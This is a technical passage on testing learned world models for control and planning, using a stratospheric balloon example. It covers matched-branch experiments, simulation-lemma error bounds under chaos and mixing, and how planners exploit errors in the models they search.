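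Subel and Zanna also compared versions saved at different stages of training. Ordinary test error was a poor predictor of how well a version responded, and for some models, versions with lower error tended to respond worse in the Atlantic. For two preindustrial models, skill in the Pacific fell late in training, from correlations of up to 0.7 to averages of 0.21 and 0.12. A developer who keeps the version with the lowest test error can therefore discard the one that responds best.

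Ablations, which hold one input fixed while the others change, don't require a new climate. They show which input a model relies on. To judge which input it should rely on, Baxter and colleagues needed physics-based models, which have errors of their own. For example, they overestimate the warming high above the tropics by nearly a factor of two, so a learned model that disagrees with them there may be right. A physics-based reference is most convincing where several such models agree with one another and with past observations.

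### Randomised actions and matched branches

An agent's designers have an advantage over climate scientists, because they can usually try the actions. If they can reset the environment, as with a simulator or a laboratory robot, they can run matched branches, which start from the same state and differ only in the action under test. Subel and Zanna measured responses this way inside their ocean model. With $\Omega^n$ for the run from starting state $n$, the response is the average difference between runs with and without the change:

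$$R(t)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\Omega^n_{\text{changed}}(t)-\Omega^n_{\text{unchanged}}(t)\big]$$

For a world model, the evaluator computes this difference twice, once in the real environment and once in the model:

1. Choose starting states from across the record, including some in which the choice of action is difficult.
2. From each state, run the real environment once with each action, using the same random disturbances in both branches if possible. Afterwards, let the same policy control both.
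3. Run the same branches in the model.
4. Compare the differences between branches in direction, size and delay. An error common to both branches cancels out, as it should, because it does not affect which action looks better.
5. Repeat with larger actions and with combinations of actions, and compare the spread of outcomes as well as the average.

Step 5 checks whether the effects of changing each input separately add up to the effect of changing them all together. They nearly did in Subel and Zanna's model, where the sum of the separate responses had a correlation of 0.99 with the combined response. It is unknown whether the same was true of the simulator, because nobody had run it with one input changed at a time.

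Matching the branches saves many trials. If the outcome has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each branch and the two branches have correlation $\rho$, the average difference over $n$ pairs has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

Suppose the balloon's distance from the station has a standard deviation of 50 kilometres and the designers want a standard error of 1 kilometre. They need 100 pairs if $\rho=0.98$ and 5,000 if $\rho=0$. Chaos separates the branches over time, so $\rho$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0. Measuring an action's effect weeks later therefore takes many more runs than measuring its immediate effect.

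The designers cannot rewind a real flight, but they can randomise actions during it. At set times, the controller climbs with a known probability $p_i$ and otherwise holds its altitude. With $a_i=1$ for a climb, $a_i=0$ for a hold, and $y_i$ for the later distance from the station, the average effect of climbing is approximately

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\frac{a_i\,y_i}{p_i}-\frac{(1-a_i)\,y_i}{1-p_i}\right]$$

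The division corrects for situations where the controller was more likely to climb. For the comparison, the evaluator starts the model from each recorded history, runs it with both actions, and averages the differences. Because the controller's choice is random, it cannot depend on a weather bulletin that is missing from the log. A model that treats the calm weather forecast in such bulletins as an effect of climbing will therefore fail the comparison.

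On real flights with $p_i=\tfrac12$, a simple comparison of average distances after climbs and after holds needs about 1,600 random choices to detect an effect of 5 kilometres at two standard errors. With one choice every three days, that takes more than 50 three-month flights, and the effect of each choice must fade before the next. Some actions, such as a descent close to the ground, are too dangerous to randomise, so the designers have to run matched branches in a physics-based simulator and accept its errors.

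## Bounding the error in a policy's value

Trials of single actions tell the designers what one climb does, but they are choosing a rule for a whole flight. They therefore need the value of each rule, which is the total or average reward it earns. Suppose the balloon earns a reward of 1 for each hour within radio range and 0 for each hour outside it. The discounted value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s$ is

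$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} g^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $g$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With rewards between 0 and 1, this value cannot exceed $1/(1-g)$, which is also roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. The long-run average value weights all steps equally:

$$\bar r^{\,\pi}=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

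With hourly steps and $g=0.999$, the agent looks about 1,000 hours ahead, or six weeks. A three-month flight lasts about 2,200 hours.

### The simulation lemma

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the classic guarantee, the simulation lemma, in work on how agents explore. It measures one-step error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that model and world give to any event. Suppose this error is at most $e$ in every state, and the model knows the rewards exactly. Write $P$ for the world's average over next states under the policy, $\hat P$ for the model's, and $V$ and $\hat V$ for the two values. Since $V=r+gPV$ and $\hat V=r+g\hat P\hat V$,

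$$V-\hat V = g\,(P-\hat P)\,V + g\,\hat P\,(V-\hat V)$$

In the first term, the model has put at most a share $e$ of the probability in the wrong place. That can change the average of $V$ by at most $e$ times the range of $V$, which is at most $1/(1-g)$. The second term averages the gap between the two values, so it cannot exceed $g$ times the largest gap $D$. Therefore

$$D\le \frac{g\,e}{1-g}+gD, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D\le\frac{g\,e}{(1-g)^2}$$

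For a model with $e=0.001$, the bound is 9.9 out of a possible 100 at $g=0.99$. At $g=0.999$ it is 999 out of 1,000, which is too loose to be useful. Making the horizon ten times longer makes the bound about a hundred times larger. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this quadratic growth as the reason some methods use rollouts of fewer than ten steps. Errors in the predicted reward matter less, because their effect on the bound grows only in proportion to the horizon.

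Part of the trouble lies in the proof. It lets the model misplace a fresh share $e$ at every step, until it has misplaced more probability than there is. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the overlap between the two distributions instead. At least a share $1-e$ of the overlap survives each step, which gives

$$D\le\frac{1}{1-g}-\frac{1}{1-g(1-e)}$$

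This bound is 9.0 out of 100 at $g=0.99$ and 500 out of 1,000 at $g=0.999$. No tighter bound follows from the same assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches this one. In a balloon version of the example, the real balloon stays in range for ever. The model is the same, except that each hour the balloon has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting and never earning another reward. At $g=0.999$, the real value is 1,000 and the model's is about 500.

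The guarantee is even weaker for choosing between policies. The model may overestimate one policy's value by $D$ and underestimate another's by $D$, so the policy with the highest predicted value can be worse than the best policy by up to $2D$. At $g=0.999$, $2D$ is nearly the full 1,000.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements must come from how developers train models, because tighter analysis would not help. But one can also assume more about the world. The bursting balloon is such a bad case because it never recovers, but many real systems do recover.

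### Why chaos makes the bound worse

Total variation doesn't depend on how far the predicted state is from the true one. If the true dynamics and the model are both deterministic but give different next states, the total variation is 1, whether those states are a millimetre or a hundred kilometres apart. With $e=1$, even the tight bound allows every reward after the first to be wrong.

Random gusts make this less severe. If the gusts are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a small error of $\delta$ in the predicted mean gives a total variation distance of about $0.4\,\delta/\sigma$. To reach $e=0.001$, the model must still predict the mean to within $0.0025\sigma$.

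The Wasserstein distance does grow with the size of the miss, and Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, derived a value bound from it. Let the model's one-step error be at most $\Delta$ in this distance, and let the reward change by at most $K_R$ per unit of distance. The stretching factor $K$ is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. After $n$ steps the error is at most $\Delta(1+K+\dots+K^{n-1})$, and adding up the discounted effects gives

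$$|V-\hat V|\le\frac{g\,K_R\,\Delta}{(1-g)(1-gK)},\qquad gK<1$$

Asadi and colleagues prove this for a system without a choice of actions, and fixing the policy turns the world into such a system. $K$ can be the smaller of the model's and the world's stretching factors.

Suppose model and world are both chaotic, with exponent $\lambda$ per step. The largest stretching cannot be less than the average, so $K\ge\exp(\lambda)$, and the condition $gK<1$ requires

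$$\frac{1}{-\ln g}<\frac1\lambda$$

The left side is the number of steps after which discounting has cut a reward's weight to 37 per cent. The right side is the Lyapunov time, in which a small error grows by a factor of 2.7. The agent's planning horizon must therefore be shorter than the Lyapunov time. For the Lorenz system in steps of 0.01 time units, this requires $g<0.991$, which limits the horizon to about 110 steps, or one and a half circuits. For the doubling map, it requires $g<\tfrac12$, so a reward ten steps ahead has less than a thousandth of its full weight.

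The bound can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the world is the doubling map and the model adds a constant bias, $x\mapsto 2x+b \bmod 1$. From almost every start, both spend equal time in equal parts of the interval, so the model's long-run average of any reward equals the world's. Yet the model's total-variation error is 1 at every step, and the Wasserstein bound fails for all but very short horizons.

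### Systems that forget their start

A guarantee for long horizons has to use how quickly the system forgets where it began. Under a fixed policy, the world is a Markov chain, meaning that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose that the distributions from any two starts draw together, so that after $n$ steps their distance is at most $C\rho^n$ times what it was, with $\rho<1$. Rudolf and Schweizer (2015), in *Perturbation theory for Markov chains via Wasserstein distance*, prove that the long-run distributions $\nu$ of the world and $\hat\nu$ of the model then satisfy

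$$W(\nu,\hat\nu)\le\frac{C}{1-\rho}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest one-step error. The model adds an error of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and $k$ steps later the world's dynamics have shrunk its effect to $C\rho^k\epsilon$. Adding up the past errors gives the bound. The error in the average reward is at most $K_R$ times as large, and no horizon appears in it.

The constant $C/(1-\rho)$ is roughly the number of past errors that still matter. A controller that removes 1 per cent of the balloon's displacement at each step has $C=1$ and $\rho=0.99$, so the constant is 100. If the model adds a spurious wind of 0.1 kilometres per step, the bound on the shift in the long-run distribution is 10 kilometres. The balloon's average position in the model is also off by 10 kilometres, so the bound cannot be improved for a system of this kind.

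A two-state chain shows how the constant grows when a system changes slowly. Suppose that from one hour to the next, a balloon in range leaves with probability $p$ and a balloon out of range returns with probability $q$. In the long run the balloon is in range for a share $q/(p+q)$ of the time, and *A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains* (Abbas, Berkhout and Heidergott, 2016) gives the constant as $1/(p+q)$. The errors here are measured in total variation, which is the Wasserstein distance when any two different states are one unit apart (*Perturbations of Markov Chains*, 2024).

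With $p=0.02$ and $q=0.08$, the balloon is in range 80 per cent of the time and the constant is 10. A model with $p=0.03$ predicts 73 per cent, an error within the bound of 10 percentage points. If both probabilities are ten times smaller and the model again overstates $p$ by 0.01, the true share is still 80 per cent, but the model predicts 40 per cent. The bound is then 100 points, which rules out no prediction. The balloon that never bursts is the extreme case, $p=q=0$, in which the effect of the starting state never fades and the constant is infinite.

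Having more states can have the same effect as slowness. Abbas and colleagues show that on a ring of states with moves only between neighbours, the constant grows in proportion to the number of states, because crossing the ring takes longer. In a star, where any state can reach any other in two steps, the constant does not depend on the number of states.

Chaos can make the constant small. If each step of the doubling map also adds a random amount between 0 and 1/1024, doubling magnifies the first of these amounts until, after 11 steps, the state is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, wherever it started. Only the last 11 errors matter, so the two long-run distributions differ by at most $11e$ in total variation. With $e=0.001$, the average reward is wrong by at most 1.1 per cent of its range. Without the doubling, the same noise would take several hundred thousand steps to remove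 the influence of the starting state.

The simulation lemma improves in the same way. One factor of $1/(1-g)$ in its bound comes from the range of $V$. If any two starting states become indistinguishable after 11 steps, their values differ by at most 11, and the bound falls to $11ge/(1-g)$. At $g=0.999$ and $e=0.001$, the bound is about 11 instead of 999, where the maximum value is 1,000.

The noise is essential here. In a deterministic system, the effect of an exactly known start never disappears, because two different states can remain different forever. The model's error must also be small compared with the noise. In the example, $e=0.001$ corresponds to a bias of about a millionth.

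### Estimating the rate of forgetting

For a system with a limited number of states, an evaluator can estimate the rate from a record. Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), in *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path*, gave the first procedure that turns one observed path into a confidence interval for the mixing time, the number of steps a chain takes to nearly forget its start. It covers reversible chains, whose long-run motion looks the same played backwards. Apart from constants and logarithms, a rough estimate needs a path of

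$$n\approx\frac{1}{\gamma\,\nu_{\min}}$$

steps, where $\gamma$ is the spectral gap, roughly the share of its memory that the chain loses per step, and $\nu_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest state. If $\gamma=0.01$ and the rarest state takes up a thousandth of the time, this is 100,000 steps, or 46 three-month flights recorded hourly. *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains* (2019) does without reversibility, which rules out winds that build slowly and collapse. According to *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time* (2024), such estimates now need about as much data as in the reversible case.

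Winds vary continuously, so the designers would have to sort them into classes, and the motion between classes is not exactly a Markov chain. If every recorded flight stayed up, the data will also suggest that a balloon's starting state soon stops affecting its later states, although a balloon on the ground stays there.

The proof still works if the model and the world swap roles, so the evaluator can instead measure how quickly the starting state stops affecting the model's predictions, by running the model from widely separated starts. The proof then requires the one-step error to be small only on average over the real states the policy visits. Held-out flights under that policy can help measure this average, but flights under another policy may not.

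### Each policy visits its own states

The distribution of states and actions that a policy visits is its occupancy. In the discounted case it is

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-g)\sum_{t=0}^\infty g^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

and the policy's value is the average reward over $d^\pi$, divided by $1-g$. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the simulation lemma in which the average error over the policy's occupancy in the model replaces the largest error anywhere. With the constant derived above, it reads

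$$|V^\pi-\hat V^\pi|\le\frac{g}{(1-g)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[e(s,a)\big]$$

A model can therefore be good enough for one policy and useless for another. Suppose its error is 0.001 at most heights but 0.05 below 18 kilometres, where it has little data. The rule that reacts at once spends 1 per cent of its time in that region, and the rule that waits spends 20 per cent, so their average errors are 0.0015 and 0.0108. At $g=0.99$ the bound for the first rule is about 15 out of 100, and for the second it exceeds 100.

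If the designers have flown only the first rule, they will measure the smaller error on their held-out data. A second form of the lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* accounts for this with a term for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the one that collected the data.

The bound for Markov chains limits how much the two policies' occupancies, their long-run distributions over states, can differ. If the policies choose different actions with probability at most $\eta$ in every state, their one-step transitions differ by at most $\eta$ in total variation, and their occupancies by at most $\eta$ times the constant. When $\eta$ is 1 per cent and the constant is 10, the occupancies differ by at most 10 per cent. With a constant of 100, the limit is 100 per cent, which any two distributions satisfy. Long-run statistics checked under the old policy therefore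 still hold approximately after a small change to it, if the system's state soon stops depending on where it started. Switching from the reactive rule to the waiting one is not a small change, because the two choose different actions whenever the balloon begins to drift.

### Judging a model by the values it gives

A planner uses only values, so a developer could require the model to get only those right. Christopher Grimm and colleagues named this idea value equivalence in 2020. Two models are equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions $v$ if, under each policy, they predict the same rewards and the same average of each $v$ over the next state.

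The balloon that circles its station is an example, because circling does not change its distance from the station. If the reward depends only on that distance, a model that omits the circling gives exactly the right value while getting every path wrong. This holds only for policies that do not push the balloon. Under a steady eastward push of strength 1, the average squared distance is 300 square kilometres in the model and 220 in reality. A planner tries many policies, and Grimm and colleagues showed that as the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models remain equivalent, until only the true dynamics are left.

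Also in 2020, Nathan Lambert and colleagues called a related problem "objective mismatch". Developers train a model to assign high probability to observed next states but then use it to earn rewards, and better predictions do not ensure higher rewards. The saved models that had low one-step errors but led to poor plans are a later example.

An agent can choose among candidate actions by predicting the final reward directly instead of simulating each step. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) compares the two approaches. An agent that simulates $H$ steps and then evaluates the result can lose up to $2(\min\{1,H\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}\}+\varepsilon_{\text{eval}})$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$ is the error per simulated step and $\varepsilon_{\text{eval}}$ is the error in judging the outcome. An agent that predicts the final reward directly, with error $\varepsilon_w$, loses at most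 $2\varepsilon_w$. This bound does not depend explicitly on $H$, but $\varepsilon_w$ may still be large because distant rewards can be hard to learn. A direct predictor also has to be retrained from scratch when the designers change the reward.

### Stable for 100,000 steps, but poor at planning

A model can also have the right long-run distribution by construction. Du and Chen (2026), in *World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals*, describe the state by internal variables that follow a standard bell curve, and a decoder turns these into images. Each step rotates the variables, which leaves the bell curve unchanged, and then replaces part of each one with fresh noise:

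$$v_i=c_i h_i+\sqrt{1-c_i^2}\;\varepsilon_i$$

Here $h_i$ is a rotated variable and $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise. If $h_i$ has variance 1, so does $v_i$, whatever value the network outputs for $c_i$. Since $c_i$ never exceeds 0.999 in absolute value, the effect of the starting state also fades over time. An evaluator can therefore sample the model's long-run distribution without a rollout by drawing from the normal distribution and decoding.

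The construction preserves the distribution under the policy that collected the data. It doesn't require each action to preserve the distribution separately, which would be too strict. For example, if an agent picks 0 or 1 at random and the next state equals its choice, the states are evenly distributed over time, but always choosing 1 leaves only state 1.

Du and Chen trained six kinds of model from images on 12 simulated control tasks, three times each, which gave 216 models. They ran each model for 100,000 steps from 8,192 starting points and counted a rollout as lost if its numbers became infinite or passed a million. They also planned with each model by sampling 64 action sequences, keeping the best eight, and sampling again near those.

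| Model | Rollouts kept | Squared error at ten steps | Failed planning evaluations, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution preserved | 100% | 0.127 | 19 |
| Distribution preserved, state and action not mixed | 99.99% | 0.142 | 19 |
| Gaussian | 51% | 0.071 | 14 |
| Conditional RealNVP, a more flexible network | 24% | 0.112 | 18 |
| Gaussian, also trained on several steps at once | 34% | 0.169 | 16 |
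| Gaussian, with a penalty for leaving the bell curve | 44% | 0.112 | 17 |

The preserving model kept all 294,912 rollouts. Its distance from the data after 100,000 steps matched the distance predicted beforehand, with an average difference of −0.0002 and a standard error of 0.0003. Part of this stability comes from the model redrawing its whole state with probability 0.001 at each step, which real balloons don't do. A version without these redraws, tried on four tasks, also kept all its rollouts.

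The Gaussian model lost about half its rollouts but predicted ten steps ahead more accurately. Some preserving models gave the observed images very low probability even though their long-run distribution was as predicted. On the Lorenz system, Du and Chen gave the long-run distribution ten times more weight in training, which cut the long-run error by a factor of 6.6 but worsened the fit to pairs of successive states.

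Planning failed for a different reason. Counting variants and extra tests, 172 of 348 planning evaluations broke down because fewer than eight of the imagined action sequences gave finite results. The preserving model did no better than the others. Its guarantee applies to actions like those in the data, but a planner picks actions because they differ from those. Du and Chen bound the drift of the distribution by how far the new policy departs from the old, but their measure of departure is infinite for a planner that chooses a single action with certainty.

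DreamerV3, an established world model trained on four of the tasks for comparison, completed all 12 planning evaluations, with a ten-step error of 0.002 against 0.121 for the preserving model. It had more than twice as many parameters as the preserving model and trained on longer sequences. Its distribution at 100,000 steps was not measured.

A smaller experiment compared planning with learned models to planning with the true dynamics, using a Duffing oscillator with random noise and a force that the agent controls. At a horizon of 5 steps, the preserving model and the Gaussian model both came within 0.004 of the cost under the true dynamics. At 500 steps, the true dynamics gave a cost of 0.796, and the cost was 0.242 higher with the preserving model and 0.001 higher with the Gaussian one. The difference between the two models is uncertain because there were three training runs, and a sign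 test on costs averaged over horizons found no significant difference. One of the Gaussian models that planned well had lost 1 per cent of its own rollouts within 1,000 steps.

The comparison of the six models has a similar weakness. None of the alternatives came close enough to the preserving model's fit for a matched comparison, so the table mixes the effect of each model's design with the quality of its fit. The comparison still establishes that a model's long-run distribution, its accuracy over a few steps and its usefulness to a planner are separate properties. An evaluator has to test all three, even when a model scores well on the first two.

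### Learning values under chaos

Chaos also makes values harder for the agent to learn. Rudd-Jones and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning, which estimates the average return (the discounted sum of rewards), with distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of returns. Marc Bellemare and colleagues had used the distributional kind in 2020 to steer real stratospheric balloons, and it beat methods that learn only averages. The distribution is also useful to the balloon's designers, since two rules with the same average hours in range may carry very different risks of losing the balloon.

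If one step can stretch a small difference in state by $K_f$, the return of a single trajectory can change by up to $K_R\sum_t(gK_f)^t$ per unit of difference in the start. Under chaos this can grow exponentially with the length of the trajectory. Rudd-Jones and colleagues prove that the distribution of returns changes by at most

$$\frac{K_R}{1-gK_P}$$

in Wasserstein distance, where $K_P$ is the stretching factor for the distributions of next states and $gK_P$ must be below 1. They conclude that a distributional method has a smoother target to learn from.

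The condition is harder to meet than they suggest. They acknowledge that $K_P$ equals $K_f$ in a deterministic, fully observed system, so there is no gain, but they expect the noise in practical problems to make $K_P$ much smaller. Adding noise with the same distribution to every state does not lower $K_P$, because the means of the next-state distributions from any two states stay as far apart as before, and the Wasserstein distance is never less than the distance between the means. Noise lowers $K_P$ only if it smooths the dynamics themselves, as it would near the peak of the tent map, where a rising slope meets a falling one. The theorem also does not show that the average next state varies less smoothly with the current state than the distribution does, because a distribution that varies smoothly has an average that varies smoothly too.

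The experiments covered four small systems, with six training runs for each method. The agent can suppress the chaos in two of the systems, the logistic map and the Ikeda map, and there the distributional method, QRDQN, did little or no better than its ordinary counterpart, DQN. QRDQN had a clearer advantage in the other two, where a swimmer has to reach a goal through a chaotic flow that it cannot suppress. But PPO, a standard method that adjusts a randomised policy directly, achieved the best return on every system except the logistic map, and converged in about a fifth of the time.

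## Planning in a loop with observation, and plans that exploit model errors

The tests so far take the actions or the policy as given. A planning agent chooses its own actions by searching the model, and it observes the world as it acts. Observation corrects the model's errors, but searching tends to find plans that look good only because of those errors.

### What observation corrects

In model predictive control, the agent makes a new plan after every step. Each time, it looks for the actions that maximise

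$$\hat{\mathbb E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} r(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})+\hat V(s_{t+H})\Big]$$

where $H$ is the planning horizon and $\hat V$ estimates the reward still to come after it. The model therefore has to be accurate mainly over the time between observations, and $\hat V$ has to be roughly right about what follows. If a balloon plans six hours ahead and $\hat V$ ignores the battery, the planner has no reason to save any charge for the seventh hour.

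Suppose a displacement doubles at every step unless the agent corrects it, and a steady wind that the model omits adds 0.01:

$$x_{t+1}=2x_t+a_t+0.01$$

The agent starts at 0 and wants to stay there. If it fixes its plan in advance, it does nothing, and after ten steps it is at $0.01\,(2^{10}-1)$, or about 10.2. If it observes $x$ at every step and sets $a=-2x$, it never gets further than 0.01 from 0. If it observes only every fifth step, it drifts to 0.31 before each correction.

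Feedback can make up for much larger errors than this. If the model multiplies displacements by 1.5 instead of 2, its forecast of an uncorrected displacement is too small by a factor of 315 after 20 steps. But an agent that uses this model and observes every step settles at 0.02.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the benefit of replanning on Wall, a simulated task in which an agent must pass through a door to reach a goal. The first plan solved 54 per cent of the problems. Letting the agent observe where it ended up and plan once more raised this to 88 per cent.

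### Similar in open loop, different under feedback

Control engineers have long known that a forecast made without feedback is a poor guide to how a system behaves with feedback. Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* gives two examples in the chapter *Robust Performance*. Both examples use transfer functions, in which $s$ stands for differentiation with respect to time, so $100/(s+1)$ means $\dot y=-y+100u$ for input $u$ and output $y$.

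Compare that system with $100/(s-1)$, which means $\dot y=y+100u$. With a constant input of 1, the first output levels off at 100, while the second grows without limit. After two time units they are at 86 and 639. Now add unit feedback, which sets the input to the gap between a target $r$ and the output, $u=r-y$. The equations become

$$\dot y=-101y+100r\qquad\text{and}\qquad \dot y=-99y+100r$$

Both outputs settle within a few hundredths of a time unit, at $0.99r$ and $1.01r$.

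The other example compares $100/(s+1)$ with

$$\frac{100}{(s+1)(0.025s+1)^2}$$

which adds two short lags. With a constant input of 1, the two outputs never differ by more than 5 on their way to 100. Under unit feedback the original system settles, but the lagged one oscillates with a period of about 0.14 time units, and the swings double in size about every half a time unit. The lags delay each correction until the output has already turned, so the correction pushes it further in the direction it is going. Reducing the gain from 100 to below 84 would make the lagged system stable.

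The Vinnicombe metric measures how different two systems are under feedback, on a scale from 0 to 1. It compares their responses to oscillating inputs of every frequency $\omega$:

$$d(P_1,P_2)=\sup_\omega\frac{|P_1(i\omega)-P_2(i\omega)|}{\sqrt{(1+|P_1(i\omega)|^2)(1+|P_2(i\omega)|^2)}}$$

A side condition sets the distance to 1 for certain pairs that would wrongly come out as close under this formula. The distance is 0.02 for the pair that diverges in open loop and 0.98 for the pair that looks alike. Glenn Vinnicombe recommended keeping the distance below one third.

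Open-loop accuracy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good control. The model has to be accurate on the time scale at which the controller corrects errors, but it can be crude on other time scales. Åström and Murray calculate that a car's cruise control loop stays stable even if the modelled response is wrong by up to 87 per cent at the most sensitive frequency, provided the omitted dynamics are themselves stable.

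The metric applies to linear systems, and learned world models are rarely linear, so an evaluator has to test the model together with the planner that will use it. A balloon model that ignores the minute it takes a valve to open could have excellent long-run statistics. But a planner that corrects the altitude every few seconds might make the balloon rise and fall in growing swings, while one that waits several minutes between corrections would not.

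### Where feedback cannot help

Feedback works only if the agent can still undo the error when it sees it. Before an irreversible action, the model's prediction therefore has to be right the first time. For example, a balloon cannot recover gas it has vented, and replanning cannot repair a glass that a gripper has dropped.

Delays and rare observations also limit how well feedback can correct errors. If each action in the doubling example took ten steps to have an effect, an error would grow about a thousandfold before the correction took effect. The agent must observe and act within the prediction horizon, which is why *Certified World Models* used that horizon to time observations.

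### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that are all equally good in reality. The model's estimate of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that any one plan is overrated by more than $3.2\sigma$ is about 0.0007, so the chance that no plan is overrated by that much is $0.9993^{1000}$, or about one half. The plan with the highest predicted value is therefore typically overrated by about $3.2\sigma$, even though the model has no bias towards any plan. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

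The overestimate grows slowly with the number of plans, averaging $1.5\sigma$ for ten plans and $4.9\sigma$ for a million. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the approximation $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ for $N$ plans in *Search or Scoring?*, which is somewhat too high for small $N$. They also note that an error shared by all the plans doesn't affect which one is chosen, so $\sigma$ should measure only the part of the error that differs between plans.

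If the balloon's designers compare two equally good rules, they should expect to overestimate the winner by about $0.56\sigma$. But if they first use the model to tune the altitude thresholds of one rule over 1,000 settings, the expected overestimate is again $3.2\sigma$, and the tuned rule will look better than the untuned one even if it isn't. Scoring the winner again with a second model removes this bias, as long as the second model's errors are independent of the first's.

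When the model's errors are independent and equal in size across plans, the chosen plan does worse than predicted on average, but a wider search still finds better plans on average if good ones exist. Wider search does harm when the errors are larger for unfamiliar plans. Suppose half of the balloon's possible plans resemble past flights. The model predicts these correctly, and their true values have a standard deviation of 10 hours in range. The other half are unfamiliar. Their true values are all 30 hours below the familiar average, but the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 30 hours.

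With ten plans to choose from, the best familiar plan looks about 12 hours better than the familiar average and the best unfamiliar one about 5 hours better, so the planner usually picks a familiar plan. With 1,000 plans, the best familiar plan looks 30 hours better and the best unfamiliar one 61 hours better. The planner almost always picks an unfamiliar plan, which delivers 30 hours less than the familiar average instead of the predicted 61 hours more. This is called model exploitation, which means choosing actions that score well only because the model is wrong about them.

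*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model is exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in the real environment. The paper considers all policies for a system with finitely many states and actions, including policies that change over time. It proves that such a pair exists unless the model ranks every pair of policies correctly, or all policies have the same value in either the model or the real environment. The theorem doesn't establish how much worse the wrongly favored policy performs in the real environment, or whether a planner would find such a pair.

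### What more search does in practice

Tian and colleagues executed a planner's current plan after every round of its search. The planner used the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, samples again around those, and repeats this 30 times. On Wall, with a public world model called DINO-WM, success rose to 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The predicted distance to the goal fell throughout, but the real distance began to rise.

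They tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8 per cent. These percentages partly reflect luck, because a problem counts as solved if any of about 30 plans succeeded. On Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a block, the figure was 16 per cent, but overall success fell only from 68 to 64 per cent.

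Among the Wall problems that CEM had solved at some point, the predicted cost was barely better than chance at distinguishing plans that still worked from those that no longer did. It scored 0.51, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The problem on Wall came from a fault in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units per unit of action, but the recorded positions change by only one. The model learned both rates and its error on held-out data was normal, but the planner found oversized actions that exploited the conflict. After Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, success rose to 82 per cent.

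More search helps when the planner has not yet found the good plans. To check whether the search or the model was at fault, Jia and colleagues scored a solution known to work with the planner's own predicted cost. If that solution has a lower predicted cost than every plan the planner tried, the search was too small; otherwise, the model is ranking bad plans too high.

On PushT, the block-pushing task, the search was too small in 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures. Using four times as many samples raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, the model's ranking was at fault in all 67 failures. There, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43.

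The result depends on the model as well as the task. When Jia and colleagues stored DINO-WM's predictor at 6-bit precision, the share of PushT failures due to bad ranking rose from 22 to 80 per cent.

A planner's predicted return can exceed its realised return for reasons other than exploiting model errors. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that every planner it tested overestimated its return, by about 2 when planning 10 steps ahead and about 2.5 when planning 30. Most of the overestimate came from a value estimate that was optimistic by design. To detect exploitation, an evaluator should look for a gap between predicted and realised return that widens as the search grows.

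### Short rollouts

Errors have less time to build up in a short rollout. In 2019, Michael Janner and colleagues proposed starting simulated rollouts from recorded states and stopping after a few steps, a method that many later systems adopted. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical World Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language-Action Models*, used this method to improve a robot policy that acts on camera images and written instructions. On long simulated tasks, the policy initially succeeded 54.6 per cent of the time. Training on rollouts of two blocks of actions raised its success rate to 66.8 per cent, and training on rollouts of four blocks raised it to 62.9 per cent, but training on rollouts of whole tasks lowered it to 52.8 per cent.

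Short rollouts rely on the value estimate for everything after their last step, and they rarely reach states far from the data. Longer rollouts can be worth the risk with a better model. In *ADM-v2*, Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict several steps ahead directly from one state and the actions that follow it. The model feeds its own output back in only once per block of steps, so errors compound more slowly.

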